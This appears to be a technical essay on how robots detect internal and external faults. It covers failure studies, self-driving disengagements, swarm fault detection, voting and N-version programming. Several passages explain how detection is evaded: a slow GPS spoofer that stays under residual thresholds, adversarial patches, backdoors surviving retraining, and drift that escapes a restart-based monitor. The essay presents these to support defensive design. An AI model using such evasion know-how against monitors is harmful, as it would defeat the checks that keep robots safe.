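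Retraining the network on trusted images may also weaken or remove a backdoor. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A company that retrained its kerb detector and tested it on ordinary streets would have no proof that the backdoor was gone.

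## Are internal threats harder to detect than external ones?

Nyagudi's claim is about how often robots fail to detect intrinsic threats. To test it directly, researchers would need to know every threat a group of robots met, whether each came from inside or outside the robot, and whether the robot detected it. Most studies of robot failures record only the causes. A study of self-driving cars also recorded whether the car or its driver acted first, which makes it the most useful evidence from the field.

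### What the failure records contain

Three studies cover robots at work. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined earlier studies of ground robots used in the military and in search and rescue. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed the operators' reports on dives by the underwater research robot Sentry. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) includes a log of one day's faults in 96 two-armed robots that were learning to pack phones.

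Other researchers have collected software bugs. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues fed invalid values into 17 robots and software libraries over five years. *Avis* (2021) sorts bug reports for the ArduPilot and PX4 drone autopilots. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises two collections of bugs from self-driving software, one from Apollo and Autoware and one from OpenPilot.

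*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, studies self-driving cars using reports that California requires from companies testing them. Companies must report a "disengagement" each time control passes from the software to the human driver because of a failure or a danger.

| Source | Sample | Internal causes | Evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy | 10 studies, 15 robot models | Moving parts such as tracks and arms caused 50% of failures in one study; the control system caused 54% in another | Classifies cause, impact and repairability, not who noticed |
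| Thierauf and Scheutz | 445 dives, 192 with a departure from the plan | Hardware was the most common cause, but no type of cause had a majority | Not measured |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 30 incidents on 22 of 96 robots | 28 of 30 (computing, network or hardware) | Describes the checks but gives no detection rate |
| Hutchison and colleagues | More than 150 bugs from 11 projects | All | Measured for the test software, not for the robots |
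| *Avis* | 215 drone autopilot bugs | All | Symptoms only |
| *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* | 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, 235 in OpenPilot | All | Causes, symptoms or components only |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 5,328 disengagements, 2014–2016 | About 98%, including outside hazards that the car failed to recognise | Whether the car or the driver acted first |

The bug collections contain only internal faults, so they cannot show whether external threats are easier to detect. The log of the 96 robots is similarly limited because it covers only incidents that interrupted a robot's work. For example, a robot dropping a phone counted as a failed task, not a fault. The control software detected crashed programs automatically, mainly through heartbeat checks and failed calls, but human operators judged whether each task had succeeded.

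### Bugs that pass the basic checks

Hutchison and colleagues changed values in the messages between a robot's programs while the system was running, and used test software to monitor for crashes, hangs and violations of safety rules. About 69% of the bugs they found caused a crash or a hang, which a heartbeat check can often detect. The share is probably lower for robots in general, because some of the tested systems had no written safety rules, and there the testers found only crashes and hangs. In one system that did have safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or a hang.

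One such bug stopped a robot's speed limit from working. The software compared the current speed with the limit, but the speed had become "not a number", a special code for an invalid result. Checking whether this code is greater than the limit always gives false, so the software never detected that the robot was speeding, and the robot kept accelerating. Its heartbeats could have continued normally throughout.

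These results partly support Nyagudi's claim, because internal faults often get past basic checks. But better checks were usually easy to write. Checks on single values, such as rejecting a speed that is not a number, would have prevented 58 of the bugs. Checks that related values agree, such as the stated size of a map and its actual dimensions, would have prevented another 40. Only 14 bugs needed something else. However, the testers injected bad values, so checks on values were likely to do well. They would do less well against physical faults such as a worn bearing.

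Other bugs give even less warning. *Avis* reports that some of the autopilot bugs had no symptoms. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes an earlier study of 569 issues in the same family of autopilots, whose developers had to rely on logs, parameters and trial and error. *DriveFuzz* (2022) found 34 bugs in self-driving software through simulated driving. A check for collisions helped detect 76% of them, but on a real road a collision comes too late to be a useful warning.

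### Who acted first in self-driving cars

Banerjee and colleagues report that the cars started 48% of the disengagements on average, but this average does not match their own breakdown. Across the five manufacturers that reported who acted, weighted by number of disengagements, the cars started about 58% and the test drivers started the rest. Bosch and GM Cruise, which had 44% of all disengagements, labelled theirs as planned tests, so their reports do not show who noticed the problem.

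The results for individual manufacturers are more informative. Three of them reported both the causes and who acted first:

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Computing faults | Recognition problems | Planning problems | Started by the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 260 | 83% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Waymo | 464 | 36% | 53% | 10% | 50% |
| Nissan | 135 | 14% | 50% | 36% | 54% |

Computing faults include crashed programs and faulty sensors. Recognition problems include failing to detect the vehicle ahead. Most of Volkswagen's disengagements came from computing faults, and the car initiated all of them. A typical entry reads "watchdog error", so the car detected an internal fault that had its own check.

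Nissan's drivers started 46% of its disengagements. Computing faults made up 14% of all its disengagements, so even if drivers started every one of those, the other 32% must have been recognition or planning problems. Drivers therefore acted first in at least 37% of Nissan's recognition and planning problems. The same calculation for Waymo gives at least 21%.

The comparison is weak evidence. Volkswagen may have reported only cases where the car asked the driver to take over. Drivers also take over as a precaution, before the car has had time to detect a problem or when there is none. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites another study in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the car enough.

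The cars have also improved. Waymo averaged about 5,200 miles between disengagements in the later of the two reports that Banerjee and colleagues used, and 29,945 miles in 2020, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The old figures are still useful for comparing kinds of problems, but not for estimating how often they occur in current cars.

### External threats that look harmless

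One argument against Nyagudi's claim is that designers know more about a system than about its surroundings. They can specify a motor's normal temperature range and the hash of an approved program, but they cannot list everything that might appear on a pavement. An external threat can also look harmless, either by accident or because an attacker designed it to.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a neural network misidentify whatever carries it. The attacker adjusts the pattern repeatedly until the network gives a wrong answer a high score. A person may see only a sticker on a road sign. The robot's self-checks still pass, and the network's confidence in its wrong answer may be high.

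Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, say that such attacks persist across different networks and conditions, and warn that a recognition error can pass straight into planning and control. A lidar may help if a patch makes the camera miss a solid object, because the lidar measures the object's shape. It helps less if the patch changes how the network reads a speed limit, and some cars have no lidar.

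False satellite signals are another example. A jammer drowns out the GPS signal, and a check for missing readings detects this quickly. A spoofer sends a counterfeit signal instead, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. If the false position drifts slowly from the true one, the residual may stay small.

Suppose the delivery robot takes five GPS readings a second and corrects its estimated position by 10% of each residual. The attacker shifts the false position sideways by 5 centimetres a second, or 1 centimetre per reading. The residual grows until each correction matches the new shift:

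residual = 1 cm ÷ 0.1 = 10 cm

If the GPS readings normally have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the residual is only a tenth of that. After a minute, the robot's position estimate is about 3 metres wrong, which could put the robot in the road. A second source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, could reveal the error. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider the defences against GPS spoofing relatively mature, so a well-equipped robot may be much harder to deceive than this one.

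Bezemskij and colleagues tested their detector on an external threat that produced plausible readings, a magnet near the robot's compass. The detector recognised the magnet slightly less well than the cyber attacks, one of which came from inside the robot. This is the closest thing to a comparison of internal and external threats on a single platform, and it goes against Nyagudi's claim. But it involved only three attacks, which the detector had already learned, and nobody had matched them for severity.

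### Why counting failures cannot settle the question

A failure log omits the faults that nobody noticed, which matter most for judging whether internal threats are harder to detect. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) quotes California's definition of a disengagement, which applies only when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safety requires the driver to take over, so a fault that neither the car nor the driver notices produces no report.

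This can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 internal faults and 1,000 external hazards, and the robots detect 40% of the faults and 80% of the hazards. Most of the undetected faults are dormant, so only 10% of the undetected faults cause a failure that somebody sees, while 90% of the undetected hazards cause a collision.

| | Detected by the robot | Undetected, but caused a visible failure | Total in the log | Apparent detection rate |
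|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 400 | 60 | 460 | 87% |
| External hazards | 800 | 180 | 980 | 82% |

Internal faults look easier to detect in the log, although the robots missed three times as many of them. Real logs may have the same problem. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) cites a study in which 94% of the recorded failures stopped the task until someone repaired the robot, and such failures are hard to miss. *Avis* excluded 150 of the 394 bug reports it reviewed because they were duplicates, false, irrelevant, or too vague to reproduce or understand. Some of the vague ones may have described real faults that left little evidence.

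Investigators also have to assign a cause after the event. Banerjee and colleagues classified undetected pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and bad weather as recognition problems. This is reasonable for engineers who want to improve the car, but it counts almost every external hazard as an internal fault. Their figure of about 98% internal causes therefore mostly reflects how they drew the categories.

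The reports on Sentry's dives are also hard to classify. Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models to classify them, and the models fully agreed on only 264 of 387 classifications (68%). The researchers settled the rest themselves. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted outside the robot caused uneven drag, which made the robot hard to control above 0.6 metres a second. An investigator could blame the hardware, the people who attached it or the resistance of the water.

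External threats often cause harm through an internal weakness, and the link may stay hidden for years. In the second Grand Challenge, a 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, Carnegie Mellon University's Highlander lost engine power and finished 11 minutes behind the winner. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports a likely explanation found only much later. The vehicle had once rolled over, which may have damaged a small fuel-injection controller, and pressing on the controller could make the engine lose power. A record made on race day could have listed the loss of power, but not the roll-over as its cause.

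### A fair comparison

An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers know about every threat, including the ones the robot misses. A fair test of the claim could work as follows:

1. **Choose one robot and fix its boundary.** Only an alarm from equipment inside the boundary counts as self-detection.
2. **Match the severity.** With the detectors and their responses switched off, measure how often each threat makes the robot fail its mission. If a weak motor causes failure on 30% of missions, compare it with an external hazard that does the same.
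3. **Include easy and hard cases of both kinds.** The internal threats could include a crashed program and altered firmware, and the external ones a jammer and a spoofer.
4. **Keep some threats secret from the people who build the detectors.** Otherwise the test measures only how well they prepared for a known list.
5. **Use the same false-alarm limit for internal and external threats.**
6. **Start each threat at a random time and measure the detection rate and delay.** For dormant faults, record the delay both from the injection and from the first error.

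Hutchison and colleagues' technique could inject many of the internal faults, because it changes only chosen messages on a live system. Testing external hazards would require real objects and signals, or a simulator that reproduces how the sensors respond to them.

To distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 80%, the researchers would need about 290 independent runs for each group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. Simulation makes this many runs practical. *RoboVAST* (2026) reports more than 31,000 simulated runs of robot navigation in one campaign with sensor dropouts and noise. The researchers would also need many different threats of each kind, because 290 runs with the same weak motor would measure only how well the robot detects weak motors.

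Each matched pair should also use the same route. In the *RoboVAST* campaigns, failures were most common at corners, in doorways and near walls. If the internal faults happened mainly in open corridors and the external hazards mainly in doorways, the experiment would partly measure the effect of location.

### Which distinction predicts detection better?

Such an experiment could also test another explanation, that detection depends less on where a threat comes from than on whether it changes something the robot checks. The table combines the two distinctions. A "dedicated sensor" here includes any software check that responds to the threat, such as a watchdog.

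| | Has a dedicated sensor | Imitates normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | An overheating motor; a crashed program | Altered firmware before its trigger date; a processor that returns a plausible wrong answer |
| External | A high kerb in view of the lidar; a jammer that blocks GPS | A slow GPS spoofer; a patch that changes how the network reads a sign |

The evidence suggests that how hard a threat is to detect depends more on whether it produces an obvious sign than on whether it is internal or external. Among internal faults, Volkswagen's cars detected computing faults that a watchdog monitored, while most of the bugs in one of Hutchison and colleagues' systems broke safety rules without causing a crash or a hang. Jamming and spoofing are both external and affect the same receiver, but only jamming removes the signal. The landers in the earlier section had trouble with both internal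 and external threats when a false reading looked real or a real one looked false.

The reasoning can become circular if "imitates normal operation" is just another name for "hard to detect". To avoid this, researchers should assign each threat to a column before they test any detector. They could check whether the threat pushes any monitored value outside its healthy range. Some threats fit neither column. A noisy bearing does not imitate a healthy one, but a robot with no vibration sensor or microphone may still miss it.

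Designers can also make an internal fault easier to detect by adding a check for it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a fault that can occur after a robot's control program crashes and restarts. A movement command meant for the old program may arrive late, and the new program could carry it out in the wrong position without any error message. The designers gave each program a unique identity and attached it to every command, so the new program can recognise and discard the old command.

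A threat's origin still matters in one respect. An external spoofer can supply false readings, but hostile code on the robot's own computer may also be able to disable the software that detects attacks.

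## What can outside observers detect that the robot cannot?

An outside observer, such as another robot, a fixed camera or a human operator, uses separate sensors and a separate computer, so a fault in the robot does not automatically affect the check. The observer can also measure how the robot actually moves, instead of relying on the robot's sensor readings. Hostile code that switches off the robot's own detector cannot so easily switch off one on another machine.

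This can make an undetectable fault detectable. The parked delivery robot with an unknown position x and sensor bias b had one equation for two unknowns. Suppose a second robot knows its own position and measures where the first one is:

- the parked robot's reading: x + b = 10
- the observer's measurement: x = 8

If a second robot that knows its own position observes the first robot 2 metres from its reported position, the first robot's readings must be off by 2 metres. If the observer's own position is wrong, the comparison shows only that the two robots disagree. An outside observer could also expose an attacker who makes the robot drift sideways and falsifies its position readings to hide the drift, because a camera across the street would record it.

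Some faults are almost impossible to measure without an outside observer. A robot whose ultrasonic transmitter has weakened still receives its neighbours' signals clearly, so its own readings look normal. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023), each robot in a simulated tunnelling team therefore checked that every neighbour within 2 metres had received its signal. In tests without this check where all five robots' transmitters wore down, the team always lost track of its position before the 15-minute run ended.

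### Why a half-broken robot can be worse than a dead one

Winfield and Nembrini's *Safety in Numbers* (2006) found that swarms tolerate complete robot failures much better than partial ones, as summarised in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025). A dead robot is just an obstacle, but a partly failed robot that can still communicate keeps influencing the others. This finding was an important exception to the assumption in early swarm research that having many robots made the group naturally tolerant of faults.

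The simulations in *Bugs with Features* show one way this happens. Each robot tries to keep a preferred distance from its neighbours, using this rule:

pull towards a neighbour = (distance − preferred distance) ÷ distance²

If the preferred distance is 0.10 metres, a neighbour 0.15 metres away exerts a pull of about 2.2, whether or not it can move. A stuck robot therefore holds back the healthy robots that gather around it, and they hold back their own neighbours. In swarms of 25 to 60 robots, the healthy robots took longer to agree on a direction when more robots were stuck, and some swarms never agreed.

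A delivery robot's heartbeat signal does not show whether the robot is stuck. If a wheel jams in a tram track, the radio and the program that sends the heartbeat still work, so the signal arrives on time.

### Flashing in step

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo's *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009) replaced the radio heartbeat with light. Firefly-style synchronisation works like this:

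1. Each robot has a counter that rises steadily. When the counter reaches its limit, the robot flashes and starts again from zero.
2. A robot that sees a neighbour flash moves its own counter forward a little.
3. After many such adjustments, the robots all flash together.
4. If a robot then fails to flash with the rest, its neighbours treat it as faulty.

A robot has to see the flashes, adjust its counter and produce light to stay in step, so the method tests more of the robot than a one-way heartbeat does. According to *Resilient robot teams*, a missing flash may mean a fault in the light sensors, the lights or the motors, but the method can't easily be extended to identify which. A robot with a jammed wheel could keep flashing on time unless its own software detected the jam and stopped the flashes. Repair was only symbolic, since the experiment counted a fault as fixed once another robot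 gripped the faulty one.

### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

Other methods detect faults from the robots' behaviour. In Tarapore and colleagues' outlier detection method, each robot summarises its neighbours' recent behaviour as a short list of features, looks for neighbours whose features are unusual for the group, and votes with the others on which robots are faulty. Nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance, and if the whole swarm switches from spreading out to gathering, gathering then counts as normal.

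Comparing robots can help an outside observer distinguish a fault from a change in the environment. A delivery robot that slows down may have a weak motor or be climbing a hill. If ten robots on the same hill all slow down, the hill is the likely cause, but if only one does, that robot probably has a fault. This inference fails when the robots face different conditions, for example if only one has driven onto ice.

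*Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes a test in which Carminati and colleagues compared Tarapore and colleagues' method with two newer methods of their own, using a swarm of 20 robots, one of them faulty. The score combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. When the robots were spreading out, Tarapore and colleagues' method scored about 0.80 to 0.85 for failed motors, and the two newer methods had a median of 1. For a complete sensor failure, all three scored between 0.4 and 0.7. A likely reason for the lower scores is that a failed motor changes the robot's movement immediately, while a robot that cannot sense obstacles may move normally until it meets one.

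### Comparing a robot with a simulation

An observer that knows a robot's control program can predict what the robot should do. Millard, Timmis and Winfield (2014) proposed having robots simulate one another. The observer starts the simulation from its neighbour's current position and runs the neighbour's control program. After a few seconds, it measures the residual, which is the difference between the predicted position and the real one.

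*Bugs with Features* points out that the prediction gets worse with time, so the observer has to restart the simulation regularly. Choosing when to restart is difficult. Suppose the simulation gets a healthy delivery robot's heading wrong by 2 degrees, and the alarm threshold is 1 metre. At 1.5 metres a second, the healthy robot would cause a false alarm after about 19 seconds. Restarting every 5 seconds prevents this, but a compromised robot that drifts sideways at 10 centimetres a second would be only half a metre off at each restart and never set off the alarm. Restarting every 15 seconds would catch the compromised robot, because its drift reaches 1.5 metres, and would still avoid the false alarm, because the healthy robot's error reaches only 0.8 metres.

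### Robots that all wear out together

In most tests of these methods, one robot fails suddenly while the rest stay healthy. In real use, dust and wear affect every robot, at different rates. O'Keeffe designed a detector for this case, inspired by how the immune system learns to attack infections and tolerate the body's own cells. The main tests used ten simulated two-wheeled robots that collected objects in a 10-metre-square arena.

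Every five seconds, each robot saves a recording of its speed, turning rate and power use. The software gives each recording a level, which starts at zero. For motor faults, the level changes as follows:

change in level = own match × (1 + 0.24 × best match with a known fault) − 0.3 × sum of neighbours' matches − 1.2

The robot's own match measures how closely the recording resembles its last 50 seconds of behaviour, and the neighbours' matches measure how closely the recording resembles theirs. A level above 1 raises an alarm, and the software deletes any recording whose level falls below 0.

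Suppose a recording of unusually slow driving resembles no known fault and its own match is 3. If none of the nine neighbours drives this way, the level rises by 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which raises an alarm. If all nine do, each with a match of 3, the level changes by 3 − 8.1 − 1.2 = −6.3, and the robot treats slow driving as normal. Three such neighbours are enough to make the change negative, so a few robots with exactly the same fault can hide it in one another.

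O'Keeffe rated each part's condition from 1 (perfect) to 0 (useless) and aimed to raise an alarm at 0.75, which was close to the best point for sending a robot to maintenance. The table gives the ranges of the median results when one robot wore out. "With memory" means the software had recordings of faults from two earlier rounds of detection.

| Fault | Version | Share of faulty time with an alarm | Condition at detection |
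|---|---|---|---|
| Worn motors | Without memory | 64–78% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Worn motors | With memory | 82–86% | 0.57–0.60 |
| Weakening signal | Without memory | 79–85% | 0.53–0.61 |
| Weakening signal | With memory | 93–100% | 0.64–0.74 |

The median share of healthy time with a false alarm was zero in every case, although the version with memory gave many brief false alarms about weakening signals. Alarms for worn motors came late. By O'Keeffe's formula, a wheel still reaches 92% of its maximum speed at 0.75, but only 67% at 0.57. Complete motor failures were much easier to detect and typically kept the alarm on for the whole run.

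The method works less well when most of the swarm is unhealthy. When six or more of the ten robots were wearing out together, it raised more false alarms about motors, because a healthy robot could then be the unusual one. When O'Keeffe suddenly cut the condition of the signal transmitters by a third, the detector usually missed the change, whether it affected one robot or all ten.

The detector is also only partly external, because each robot runs it on its own recordings and compares them with data from its neighbours. A compromised robot could skip the check or send its neighbours false data about its behaviour.

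### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault appears, disappears and may return, like a GPS receiver that loses accuracy between tall buildings. A detector that judges 50 seconds of behaviour at once may miss an error that lasts one second. Oğuz and colleagues worked on a formation in which robots receive position data through a chain of other robots that starts with a leader. Their method has four steps:

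1. Before any fault occurs, each robot finds backup routes to the leader through other robots.
2. It compares the position data from its normal route with the data from each backup.
3. If at least half of the backups indicate a fault, it switches to one of them.
4. It returns to the normal route once the differences have settled, with a minimum wait to prevent rapid switching.

In simulations with 20 robots, the method worked best when faults were frequent. The figures below are for a robot that receives data directly from two others, one of which is faulty, over a link with 1% noise:

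| Probability of a fault | Faults detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 27% | 33% |
| 35% or more | About 75% or more | Below about 10% |

Most working robots would be much closer to the first row. If these rates apply to every check, 10,000 checks would include 100 faults. The method would detect 27 of them and raise about 3,270 false alarms. False alarms do less harm here than in most systems because the robot only switches to another route, but an operator could not use the alarms as a list of faults to repair.

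Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots with a 10% fault probability. Without protection, the whole formation broke down within 25 seconds. With the method, nearly all the robots kept their places until a 20-second burst in which the fault probability rose to 35%. About half had lost their places by the end of the burst, and just over 30 were still in formation after 100 seconds. The method assumes that the leader is healthy and that at least one route to it is fault-free. The tests covered only faults that shift the data, not stuck readings or sudden spikes.

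### Judging neighbours by sight

Robots can send false messages or lose contact, which is a reason to use observers that don't rely on messages. But when an observer moves, its own motion changes what its camera records. A stuck neighbour appears to move backwards as the observer drives past, and a healthy neighbour driving alongside at the same speed appears to stand still.

*Bugs with Features* solves this by copying locusts, which walk in short bursts. Each robot alternates between driving and pausing, and is paused roughly 30% of the time. During a pause, any motion it sees comes from its neighbours, so it marks any that stay still as faulty. When it drives again, it keeps its distance from the faulty robots but no longer follows them.

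A healthy robot can be mistaken for a faulty one when it pauses, because it also stands still. Two robots that pause together may each mark the other as faulty, and if they then avoid each other, the swarm can split into groups that head in different directions. The best remedy in the tests was for a robot to treat each suspect as faulty only half the time, choosing at random at every step. A stuck robot then has less influence, and a healthy robot marked by mistake does not lose contact with the group.

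In simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots, with none, 10% or 20% of them stuck, the healthy robots stayed aligned at least as well with the method as without it. The improvement was greatest when the most robots were stuck. However, repeated stops slowed swarms that had few faults. Surprisingly, the pause settings that caused more mistaken identifications also tended to keep the swarm better aligned, so the detector with the lowest error rate is not always the best for the task.

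After the researchers adjusted the detection thresholds, the method also helped when the faulty robots moved at 30% of normal speed instead of stopping. However, the simulated cameras had no measurement errors from limited resolution, and the robots could always recognise a neighbour that was fully in view. Rain, glare and dirty lenses would make the task harder.

### When the observers are wrong

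Observers see behaviour and must infer its cause. A delivery robot stopped on the pavement may have a jammed wheel, a flat battery or a pedestrian in front of it. In the last case it is behaving correctly, even if every other robot in the street is moving. Observers also miss faults that do not yet affect behaviour, so the altered firmware would pass every comparison until its trigger date. *Resilient robot teams* describes one exception, in which robots exchange cryptographic proofs of their integrity before they cooperate, much as in remote attestation.

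Lost messages create another trade-off, between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose a robot sends a heartbeat every second, and the network loses 10% of them at random. An observer that raises an alarm after three missing heartbeats in a row will raise a false alarm about every 18 minutes. Waiting for six extends this to about 13 days but doubles the time it takes to detect a real crash. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind a building, so false alarms would be more frequent.

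The observers may themselves be faulty, and a group can then persuade a healthy robot that it is wrong. Chin and Pinciroli (2024), in *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms*, studied robots that estimate what share of a floor's tiles is black. Each robot has a sensor that sometimes reports the wrong colour, and may be mistaken about how often. It can correct its belief from its neighbours' estimates:

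sensor accuracy = (share of readings that were black + neighbours' estimate − 1) ÷ (2 × neighbours' estimate − 1)

Suppose 80% of the tiles are black and the sensor is right 70% of the time. It will report black for 62% of tiles. If the neighbours correctly estimate 80%, the formula gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.7, the sensor's true accuracy. If they wrongly estimate 70%, it gives 0.32 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8, so the robot trusts its sensor too much. The robot would then infer from its own readings that 70% of the tiles are black, which matches its neighbours' estimate and removes the disagreement that might have exposed their error.

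To limit this problem, Chin and Pinciroli let a robot correct itself only when its estimate differs from its neighbours' by a statistically significant amount. They expected this to work best when robots with wrong beliefs were a minority. In their experiments, it still helped a great deal when they were no longer a minority, but it had clear limits when every robot started with a wrong belief.

A hostile observer can cause the same harm on purpose by accusing a healthy robot, vouching for a compromised one or reporting false data about itself. Voting helps only while honest robots outnumber the others, and the same kind of limit applies when units test one another.

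### Operators and telemetry

A human operator can use information that no robot in the swarm has, such as a street closure for a parade. The test drivers in the California reports were observers of this kind and worked with almost no delay.

A remote operator usually depends on telemetry, the measurements that a robot sends over a communication link. The operator has a separate computer and separate judgement but still relies on the robot's sensors. If the delivery robot's position sensor is biased, the position shown on the operator's map will be wrong by the same amount. A pavement camera or a call from a customer can provide an independent view. The operator can also compare robots in the fleet, for instance to find one that draws more current than others on the same street.

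Delays limit what the operator can do. Suppose the robot reports once a second, the link takes 0.1 seconds each way and the operator reacts in 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, a problem begins just after a report:

1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.7 seconds

The robot travels about 2.6 metres in that time, even when the operator is watching it closely. If the operator watches 30 robots in turn for two seconds each, the average wait before anyone looks at the right one is almost half a minute, during which it travels more than 40 metres. Automatic alarms can direct the operator's attention, but they bring back the problem of choosing a threshold. Infrequent reports can also miss short faults. A 0.2-second dip in speed has only a 20% chance of appearing in telemetry that samples the speed once a second.

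For a spacecraft, signal delay may rule out any intervention from Earth. A radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive. Schiaparelli released its parachute too early and hit the ground 39 seconds later, before any signal of the mistake could reach Earth. The delay from the Moon is only about 1.3 seconds, but operators who relied on Hakuto-R's own altitude estimate would have had the same wrong value as the lander.

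## How can a robot be designed to survive faults it does not detect?

An operator or another robot may notice a fault too late, or may have the same wrong information as the faulty robot. Designers therefore also try to limit the harm a fault can do before anyone identifies it. Voting, backup controllers, scheduled restarts and trial-and-error adaptation can all do this, but each relies on something else working correctly.

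### Majority voting

Suppose the delivery robot has three navigation computers, and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. If one computer fails, the robot does not need to know why. If each computer has a 0.01 probability of failing on a mission and the failures are independent, the probability that two or three fail is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about one mission in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single computer. Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures are common-mode. All three computers then fail together with probability 0.0005, and each fails separately with probability 0.0095:

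0.0005 + 3 × 0.0095² × 0.9905 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0008

Common-mode faults make up only a twentieth of each computer's failures, but they now cause about two-thirds of the failures of the whole system. Adding more computers barely helps:

| Computers | Probability of failure, all faults independent | Probability of failure, 5% common-mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

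Going from three computers to five would make failure about 30 times rarer if there were no common-mode faults. With common-mode faults included, the two extra computers prevent only about a third of failures, and no number of identical computers can bring the probability of failure below 0.0005.

Voting works well against hardware faults that affect one unit at a time, including a processor that gives wrong answers without reporting an error. It requires three times the computers, power and weight, and the voter is a new point of failure. If the voter had a 0.001 probability of failing on each mission, it would cause more failures than the three computers do.

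Voting can also hide the failure of a computer, and with it the loss of protection against a second failure. If one of the three computers has failed unnoticed, the other two must both work, and the probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, twice that of a single computer. The voter should therefore report every disagreement, even when the robot can keep operating.

### Dissimilar programs

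Designers can reduce common-mode faults by using units that do the same job in different ways. On Ariane 5, for example, a third inertial unit with different software might have kept working. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a layered control system for critical operations, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main common-cause concern there is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is dissimilar design.

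In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The method improves reliability most if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

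The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

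Two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together about twice, but they did so 325 times. In a majority vote with a third program that never failed, these two could produce a wrong result up to 325 times. That is fewer failures than either program had alone, but about 150 times as many as expected if their failures were independent.

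About half the faults found were in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics rather than to the specification. If the specification had been wrong, the error could have affected all 27 programs.

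The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. In the later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accuse some supporters of the method of misrepresenting this work.

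It is hard to determine by testing how independently two very reliable programs fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If a system must fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, testers would have to run thousands of copies for decades to observe even a few joint failures.

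The main objection to N-version programming used to be cost, because N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same specification. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may contain the same errors wherever it misunderstands the specification, much as the students' programs did.

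### Units that send conflicting messages

A vote can also fail because the units receive different information. Suppose the delivery robot's navigation computer decides whether to cross a road and sends the decision to separate controllers for the left and right wheels. If the controllers receive different decisions, one may drive while the other brakes, and the robot may turn into traffic. To prevent this, the controllers exchange the decisions they received. Healthy controllers must always agree, and they must follow the navigation computer's decision if that computer is healthy.

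With three units, no rule can guarantee both. Imperial College London teaches the proof through two cases, which look like this on the robot:

- **The right controller is faulty.** The navigation computer sends "go" to both controllers, but the right one tells the left one that it received "stop".
- **The navigation computer is faulty.** It sends "go" to the left controller and "stop" to the right one, which correctly reports "stop".

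In both cases, the left controller receives "go" from the navigation computer and "stop" from the right controller. It must go because the navigation computer might be healthy. But when the navigation computer is faulty, the right controller receives "stop" from it and "go" from the left controller, and must stop for the same reason. The two healthy controllers then do opposite things.

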